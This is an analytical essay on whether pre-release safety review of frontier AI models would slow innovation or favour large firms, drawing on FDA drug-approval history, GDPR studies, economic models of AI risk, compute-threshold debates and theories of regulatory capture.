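Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA used that law to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the market. Congress tightened the law anyway after the scandal. It required manufacturers to prove that a drug also worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline for the agency's decisions.

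In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic estimate of the loss. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the drop the 1962 law caused, he fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

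Fewer new drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked at how new drugs sold after doctors had tried them. If exaggerated advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales should have fallen as doctors learned better, but they hardly fell over four years. Hospitals, where committees of specialists often chose the drugs, were slow to buy new drugs from before 1962, but they doubled those drugs' share of their purchases within four years.

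His evidence from the American Medical Association's drug reviews was more mixed. By his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective, unproven or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He argued that the money wasted on such drugs was small and had fallen only in line with the value of new drugs overall.

Peltzman estimated the loss from missing drugs at $300–400 million a year and the loss from weaker price competition at about $50 million. He estimated the savings on ineffective drugs at well under $100 million. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' prescription spending.

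Senators and FDA officials attacked Peltzman's study at hearings in 1973. Officials argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, and Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales do not measure scientific merit. When Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing, he mentioned practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain that some asthma patients could tolerate better than the American alternative. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans had therefore missed a useful drug but also avoided the injuries it caused. The FDA changed its position in 1974, when the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered gains in safety, effectiveness and convenience.

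Peltzman's weakest step was to blame the law for everything his statistical model could not explain. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies as well as legislators, and chemists may already have found many of the easier drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, because British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same scare under lighter rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

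After a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski and his colleagues concluded that regulation had raised the cost of each new American drug by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3. That was more than a third of the total increase, so the law did serious damage to research, though less than Peltzman had claimed. Their figure may be too low, because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

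### What happened when approval got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, which they calculated by converting economic gains into life-years, not by counting patients who survived. Their extreme upper limit for the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was about 56,000 life-years lost. Tomas Philipson and Eric Sun later put the gain from faster reviews at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6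 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the gain slightly exceeds the highest estimate of the safety cost.

Deadlines may push reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter corrected mistakes the FDA found in his data and kept his conclusion. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of severe safety problems.

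OpenAI's blueprint has a similar weakness, since a developer could release its model if CAISI ran out of time. But the FDA also became much faster at reviewing after it hired more people, and the benefits seem to have exceeded the harm. Both sides of the AI debate can cite this, because it supports the complaint that slow review does harm and shows that a regulator can speed up without giving up its power to refuse approval.

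### How far AI models resemble drugs

The waits proposed for AI are much shorter than those for drugs, mostly between 30 and 90 days. A drug needs years of human trials before the FDA starts its review, and Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes a report by Philipson on the value of approving treatments one to six years sooner. But AI models become outdated quickly. If a better model replaces one after six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of its commercial life, while a 27-month review takes up about a ninth of a 20-year drug patent.

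The 1962 law also required companies to prove that their products worked, a requirement that no major AI proposal includes. Peltzman measured the cost of adding that requirement to an existing duty to show that products were safe. A comparable AI law would require a developer to prove that its chatbot gave good legal advice before anyone could use it. His study is much weaker evidence about the cost of a check limited to a few catastrophic dangers.

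Peltzman's method also relied on buyers learning from experience. A doctor who sees a drug fail will stop prescribing it, but someone who buys an AI model to attack a hospital will be satisfied if the attack works. The hospital is not the customer, so sales don't reflect the harm to it. Peltzman himself called his analysis inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, and the debate over AI is about those extremes. He studied safety separately. According to Seidman, he tentatively concluded that the law had neither made drugs much safer nor held up any extraordinary advance, though he thought it went too far in avoiding risk.

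Finally, drug regulators have better tests. A trial can compare how many patients recover with and without a drug. Tests for loss of control over AI are far less settled, so a review is less likely to catch that kind of defect, which makes any given delay harder to justify. The drug record is strong evidence that an approval office with no deadline can do lasting damage to innovation, but poor evidence about how much would be lost to a month of testing for biological and cyber dangers.

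### Economic models of the best speed

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, and his co-author Todd Lensman built a model in which going slowly has a purpose. In the economy that Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that it ever will. An industry should switch when

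gain now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Their example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology will eventually lead to a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, in the least dangerous industries, and to speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one. If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

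A more capable technology should spread more slowly, which is the opposite of what accelerationists expect. This is partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because its future gains are so large that a short wait takes away only a small part of the total.

Different assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If every industry could switch back after a disaster, the expected loss in the formula would be zero, and each industry should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Thierer and Wildavsky would answer that people learn by using things. If they are right, a slow start in safe industries still makes sense, but people would learn nothing if the technology were kept out of use altogether. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help learning,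 and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their argument for slow adoption is also about how a technology spreads through the economy over decades, so it doesn't show that any particular AI model should wait 30 days before release.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers a harsher choice. In the simplest version in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years, *T*, to use it before stopping for good. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01*T*), and income grows to *c* = e^(0.1*T*) times its starting level. Society should stop when

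value of a year of life ÷ a year's income = growth rate ÷ risk = 10%/1% = 10.

The ratio on the left starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra money declines. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the satisfaction from extra money declines somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic (a "relative risk aversion" of 2), society should stop after only four and a half years, with incomes up 57 per cent and a total risk of about 4 per cent. Satisfaction then has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

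Safety work is very valuable in this model. With the more cautious preferences, halving the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent would make it worth using AI for 11 years instead of four and a half, and people would end up three times as rich as at the start. An accelerationist who accepted the model would want testing that reduced the risk without slowing growth much.

The result changes again if AI extends lives. Jones finds that people should then accept much more risk, because the possible gain, like the possible loss, is in years of life, which do not lose their appeal the way money does. A treatment that doubled everyone's remaining years but had a 50 per cent chance of killing them all would leave life expectancy unchanged. The model's results are also sensitive to small choices. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an effective altruism forum post, added the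 option of a pause. Its writer later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI, takes the argument about longer lives furthest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing, rather than to playing Russian roulette. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a young adult. Building it therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

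Bostrom's more detailed models allow for progress in safety research and for the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. In these models, accepting a high risk is still often worthwhile. But under many of the models' assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A review before release would add a pause at roughly that point.

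The calculation used to answer Andreessen's claim about delay and deaths also applies under Bostrom's assumptions. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.06 per cent of humanity every month. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a month's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Safety researchers might well reduce the risk by that much in their first month of studying a finished system, but probably not in their fiftieth.

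The most important assumption in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people who are already alive count. If future generations count as well, extinction also destroys everything they would have had, while a delay deprives them of almost nothing. Bostrom drew that conclusion in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, where he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing* on the forum LessWrong, he said that he does not endorse the narrower view all things considered and was working out its implications as one part of a larger question. This did not satisfy Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

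None of this applies directly to a review of next month's chatbot. Delaying a release by 30 days delays a cure for ageing by 30 days only if research stops as well, and a developer can usually keep using the model internally while officials test it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Jones's also have a single decision-maker for the whole world, with no rival such as China that could carry on during a pause. And a pause reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems, since 90 days in a queue would delay the benefits to the public without making the model any safer.

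## Do safety rules favour large firms?

Complying with a safety rule takes money as well as time, and much of the cost doesn't depend on how much the developer sells. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year in staff, lawyers and tests. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance. If it had been earning a 5 per cent profit, or $1 million, it would now lose $1 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, and $2 million is about 0.003 per cent of that.

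Writing a safety framework and setting up a way to report incidents are fixed costs, meaning they are roughly the same for a company of any size. The cost of testing depends mostly on how many models a company releases and what they can do. Other costs grow with the company, such as the EU's fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or the levy that New York will charge large developers to pay for its new office.

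It is harder to say whether delay favours large firms. A large company loses more sales during a 90-day review, but it has older products to sell in the meantime. A startup that has $36 million in the bank, spends $3 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $9 million, a quarter of its money, while it waited.

Legislators can make some fixed costs proportional to revenue. If a public testing body cost $100 million a year and the industry's annual revenue was $200 billion, a levy of 0.05 per cent on each developer's revenue would fund it. A startup with revenue of $20 million would pay $10,000, though it would still need staff to work with the testers.

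Most AI startups don't train large models. They buy access to another company's model and build a product on it, so they would bear only the costs that their supplier passed on, and $2 million spread over Anthropic's customers is too little to notice. They have more reason to fear a long review that delays their access to a better model.

Kahn, who defends regulation, accepts that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do. He thinks the public is better off with the rules anyway. A rule that favours large firms can still be worth having, but it matters how large the advantage is and whether a better-designed rule would remove it.

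### What happened under Europe's privacy law

Critics most often cite evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018. It restricts what organisations may do with personal data, and almost every business that handles such data has to comply, whatever its size.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them, they estimated that the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large partly because developers can't predict which apps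 will succeed, so when they make fewer apps, some of the missing ones would have been successful.

The law applied to the whole European market at once, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Other changes at Google Play may therefore explain part of the drop. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with tools for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. A week afterwards, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

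The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. Four suppliers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the smallest disappears and the others keep their relative sizes, the figure rises by 19 per cent, to about 0.36. The rise that Johnson and his colleagues measured is therefore about as large as if a supplier with a tenth of the market had disappeared. Google and Facebook gained most. But the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, and lasted only among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

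Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR. In the 2018 version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, they found that the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week than the US comparison would predict, and that the average deal raised 39.6 per cent less money. The study covers only the first few months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

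These studies are good evidence that regulation affects competition, but weaker evidence that fixed costs are the reason, because none of them separates the cost of compliance from the law's other effects. Some apps probably closed because they depended on personal data they could no longer use, and they would have closed even if the paperwork had been free. Websites also had a reason besides cost to prefer Google, since a site can be held responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, and a well-known supplier feels safer.

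That last effect could carry over to AI. A hospital worried about lawsuits may choose a model from a company with a thousand-page safety file, even if the law exempts smaller developers from producing one. The collapse in new apps is much less likely to recur, because the GDPR applied to hundreds of thousands of small developers, while the main American proposals for frontier AI cover a handful of companies. The European results are mostly evidence against an AI law that doesn't exempt small developers.

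### How much AI rules might cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected an average "high-risk" system, such as recruitment software, to cost about €170,000. Complying with the Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, a total increase of 5 to 9 per cent. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a firm with €1 million in annual revenue, the setup cost would be a fifth to a third of a year's sales, due before it sold anything under the new rules.

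These figures are for products that use AI, which many small firms make. For frontier models, the closest American estimate comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but never finalized. It would have required developers training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report every quarter on their training plans, security and test results. The department estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or $50,000 at $150 an hour.

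Reporting is the cheap part of compliance. Neither estimate includes compulsory outside tests for biological and cyber dangers, which need specialists and a lot of computing time. But even if a full programme cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend only 4 per cent of its revenue on it. That would hurt firms of that size but close few of them. The same programme would take all the revenue of the $20 million startup.

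### Exemptions

Most American proposals therefore exempt small developers from at least the heavier duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills tend to set high thresholds for training compute, and that legislators also use training costs or revenue to decide who is covered.

| Rule or proposal | Compute line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None |
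| California's vetoed SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, heavier duties | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal | None given | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

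PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the 2025 figures. In Congress, the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead cover models based on their capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. The Act's main duty is to give the government access to these models for testing, with no approval required, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

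A revenue test protects small firms most directly because it measures their ability to pay, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The DeepSeek model that troubled Buterin cost about $6 million to train, and a company with no revenue can publish the weights of a capable model. A test based on research spending covers rich laboratories that have no product yet, but it also misses models that are cheap to train. A compute threshold comes closer to measuring what a model can do, though it doesn't measure whether the developer can afford the safety tests.

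Exemptions for smaller firms can also discourage growth. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size. An AI company with $499 million in revenue is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a $2 million cost, but it might do so to avoid an open-ended wait for a licence.

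The more small developers a law exempts, the more it depends on only large developers building dangerous models. If a government agency tested models at public expense, the law could cover a small company with a dangerous model without bankrupting it.

### The fight over 10^25

In October 2026, Anthropic representatives were pitching a draft federal bill to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). After the text leaked, Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

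Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI down. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and the details of a threshold had begun to matter. Sacks said the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below the leading models, which use roughly 10^27. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, developers of much weaker models would face rules meant for advanced ones, and companies with more money would absorb the costs more easily.

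Amodei had described Anthropic's aim as the opposite in August. Kahn quotes him as writing that the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Amodei pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and how advanced a model is.

A rough estimate of training costs helps to test both claims. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's full speed, and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then

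training cost = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion |

Salaries, data and failed experiments can multiply these totals, but Sacks is clearly right about the compute threshold. A startup can raise $14 million in an ordinary venture round. If no other exemption applied, a $2 million compliance bill would add 14 per cent to the cost of training a $14 million model, compared with 0.14 per cent for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

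Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) covers a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the number of companies covered as small.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the October draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). If the draft keeps both parts of the test, a startup that spends $14 million on a training run stays exempt.

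By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. One came from Mistral, a French company that would have been over Anthropic's compute threshold but still exempt, because its revenue was then far below $500 million.

Sacks did write "eventually", and successful startups grow. One that tripled its revenue every year would go from $20 million to $540 million in three years and lose its exemption. But a $2 million compliance bill would then take about 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The financial test would have exempted the startup while it was smaller, when that fixed cost could have done the most harm.

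A better version of Sacks's objection concerns companies that can afford the tests but whose models are far behind the best available. For example, a company might make $600 million a year from a coding assistant and train its own model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The government would probably learn little if that model were tested as heavily as Anthropic's latest. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as in California and New York, would exempt that company and still cover the leading laboratories.

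The argument for the lower threshold is that 10^25 FLOP may produce more capable models in future. Anthropic writes in the framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. This is sensible on safety grounds, but it also gives Sacks some reason to expect the rules' scope to grow.

So Amodei's description fits the framework. The framework's revenue threshold is five times the one Anthropic proposed in 2025, which spares more small companies. His assurance is a less reliable guide to the draft bill, because he said on December 7 that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The draft also had critics on the other side. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety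 first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it weaker than a rival bill already in Congress. Whether Anthropic hopes to gain from its proposals is a separate question from how they would affect its competitors.

### A fixed line while prices fall

As computing gets cheaper, many more companies will be able to reach a compute threshold that only well-funded ones can reach today. Suppose the price of an operation halves every two years. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then cost $3.5 million after four years and about $430,000 after ten. The $2 million compliance bill would go from a seventh of the training cost today to more than half after four years and more than four times the training cost after ten. Under a law with a compute threshold and no financial test, Sacks's prediction would come true simply because computing got cheaper.

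The gap between the line and the frontier also widens over time. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, close to the trend of the past decade, a line 100 times below the frontier today would be 1,600 times below it in two years.

Legislators could let the threshold change as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 paired its compute threshold with a cost of $100 million. At the prices used above, that buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would buy twice as much if the price halved, so a threshold set in dollars automatically corresponds to more compute as chips improve. The EU instead lets the Commission change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

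Another option is to tie the line to the largest known training run. With the largest run at 10^27 FLOP, a line set at a tenth of it would be 10^26 FLOP today, and the number of companies above it would stay roughly constant over the years. This version would best answer Sacks's complaint, but it could exempt increasingly capable models. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the line rises to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds, a model just under the new line would be equivalent to one trained with about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP using today's methods. It would be exempt despite being slightly more capable than the best model in the world a year earlier.

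Whether that is acceptable depends on what makes a model dangerous. In cybersecurity, danger is partly relative, because defenders who use the newest model can find and fix the weaknesses that last year's model could exploit. In biology, a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better model exists. A moving compute line would work well for general duties such as publishing a safety framework, but a few narrow dangers need a test based on what a model can do, and that test should apply to small companies too.

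A capability test brings back some of the costs that the exemption was supposed to remove, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it. A short screening test could keep these costs manageable. If screening cost $50,000 and one model in twenty then needed a $2 million evaluation, the expected cost would be $150,000 per model, but a startup whose model needed the evaluation would pay $2.05 million.

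### Why a licence is harder on open-weight models

A licence will burden a developer that publishes its model's weights more than one that doesn't, even if both face the same test and fee. If testers find that a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can add a filter on its own servers and try again. An open-weight developer can't rely on a filter, because users can remove it. It has to either withhold the model or remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, which is harder and may damage useful skills in related subjects.

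An open-weight developer also earns less from each model, because anyone can host the weights and sell access to them. University groups and volunteers may earn nothing.

People constantly retrain open models for new languages, professions and tasks. If 1,000 people each published a version of a licensed model, and every version needed its own five-week review, one testing team would need about 96 years to finish. Exempting modified versions would let someone strip the safeguards from an approved model and publish the result.

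The EU has chosen a middle course. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Act also exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk therefore matters more to open-source developers than to closed ones.

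American startups have a large stake in how legislators draft compute thresholds, since a badly drafted one could affect companies that build on open-weight models. In July, Sacks named two startups, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, that had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was attacking attempts to brand Chinese models as products of stolen intellectual property, because he thought such branding would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development.

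Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developer, Moonshot, trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. A startup could bring the total to 10^25 by adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training, for less than $6 million at the prices above. The startup would then be over the threshold if the law counts Moonshot's compute, but well under it if the law counts only the startup's own. A financial test would protect the startup in either case until it had a very popular product.

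Safety-first writers have a good answer to part of this. Open-weight models face a heavier burden because nobody can recall them after release, and a rule that ignored this difference would favour open developers at everyone else's risk. In August, Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks, as Kahn reports. But if the release test is so strict that no openly published model above a certain level of ability can pass, the licence is in effect a ban on those models, and legislators who want that ban should defend it as one.

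A disclosure rule burdens open developers much less. They can publish a safety plan and test results as easily as anyone else, and they already release their weights for outsiders to check. Most of the harm particular to open developers comes from requirements that assume the developer keeps control of the model, such as a duty to monitor users or a power to order a recall.

### Compute would concentrate the industry anyway

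Safety rules are a small part of what keeps newcomers out of frontier AI. The chips needed to train a 10^27 FLOP model cost $1.4 billion, 700 times the $2 million cost of compliance, and a company needs more chips to serve its customers. This is why Amodei expects AI to concentrate power with or without regulation.

The companies that own the computing power also invest in the AI developers that need it. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to developers of large AI models. These links existed before California's SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, so those rules can't have caused them.

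This is a strong reply to the claim that regulation would create a concentrated industry, but a weaker reply to the claim that it would make existing concentration worse. The cost of training keeps newcomers out at 10^27 but not at 10^25, where a few million dollars can buy a useful model that undercuts the leaders on price. Compliance costs can harm competition most at that lower level. For companies training models there, whether Congress writes a financial test into the law matters far more than whether it chooses a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26.

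Exempting smaller companies could even narrow the gap between them and the leading ones. If only the leading companies had to wait 90 days before each release, their smaller competitors would have three extra months to catch up with every generation. That would help the smaller companies, as Amodei says he intends, but it would also reduce the time that safety researchers gain from the wait, since an exempt company might release something just as capable before the 90 days were over.

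## Are calls for safety rules an attempt at regulatory capture?

A company that asks for a safety rule may want to protect the public, hold back its competitors, or both. David Sacks and Marc Andreessen suspect that the AI companies asking for rules mostly want to hold back competitors. Economists have suspected the same of companies in other industries for more than fifty years.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

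George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He rejected the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Governments, unlike companies, can force people to act, and an industry that gains influence over this power can obtain subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices.

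Stigler thought most industries would rather have limits on newcomers than cash subsidies. If five airlines share a $1 billion subsidy, each gets $200 million. But the money attracts new airlines, and once there are 20, each gets only $50 million. A licensing requirement that keeps newcomers out protects existing companies' profits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start up since 1938.

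Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, so the railroads wanted low limits. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could compete with the railroad.

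The finding about roads fits the public-interest view just as well, because heavy trucks damage weak roads. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug approval remains the classic one, prefers a milder version of the theory. He thinks a safety rule can do more good than harm and still favour large, established companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article doesn't contain the phrase "regulatory capture".

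If Stigler is right, licensing is the AI rule to worry about most, since an office that can refuse newcomers can protect the companies it has already approved. But he also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest companies do not always win. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 per cent. The exemptions for small developers in most American AI bills are the sort of favour he would have expected.

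The railroads' campaign against trucks also suggests that AI companies may not be the only ones trying to capture an AI regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, educators, health care and the media among the groups whose income AI threatens. These groups could press a licensing office to block competing AI products. They would have fewer grounds for doing so if the law limited the office to a few catastrophic dangers, as Anthropic's June framework would.

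### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some basic economics. Many of them already knew it, and he was more surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors have to close. The two groups don't need to cooperate.

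Yandle thought regulators also had their own interests. They prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave them fewer decisions to get wrong. For example, petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have cut emissions as much at a far lower cost. The same preference might lead an AI regulator to keep a crude compute threshold long after it had stopped measuring danger.

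Sixteen years later, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory helps explain why a law attracts support, but it doesn't show whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

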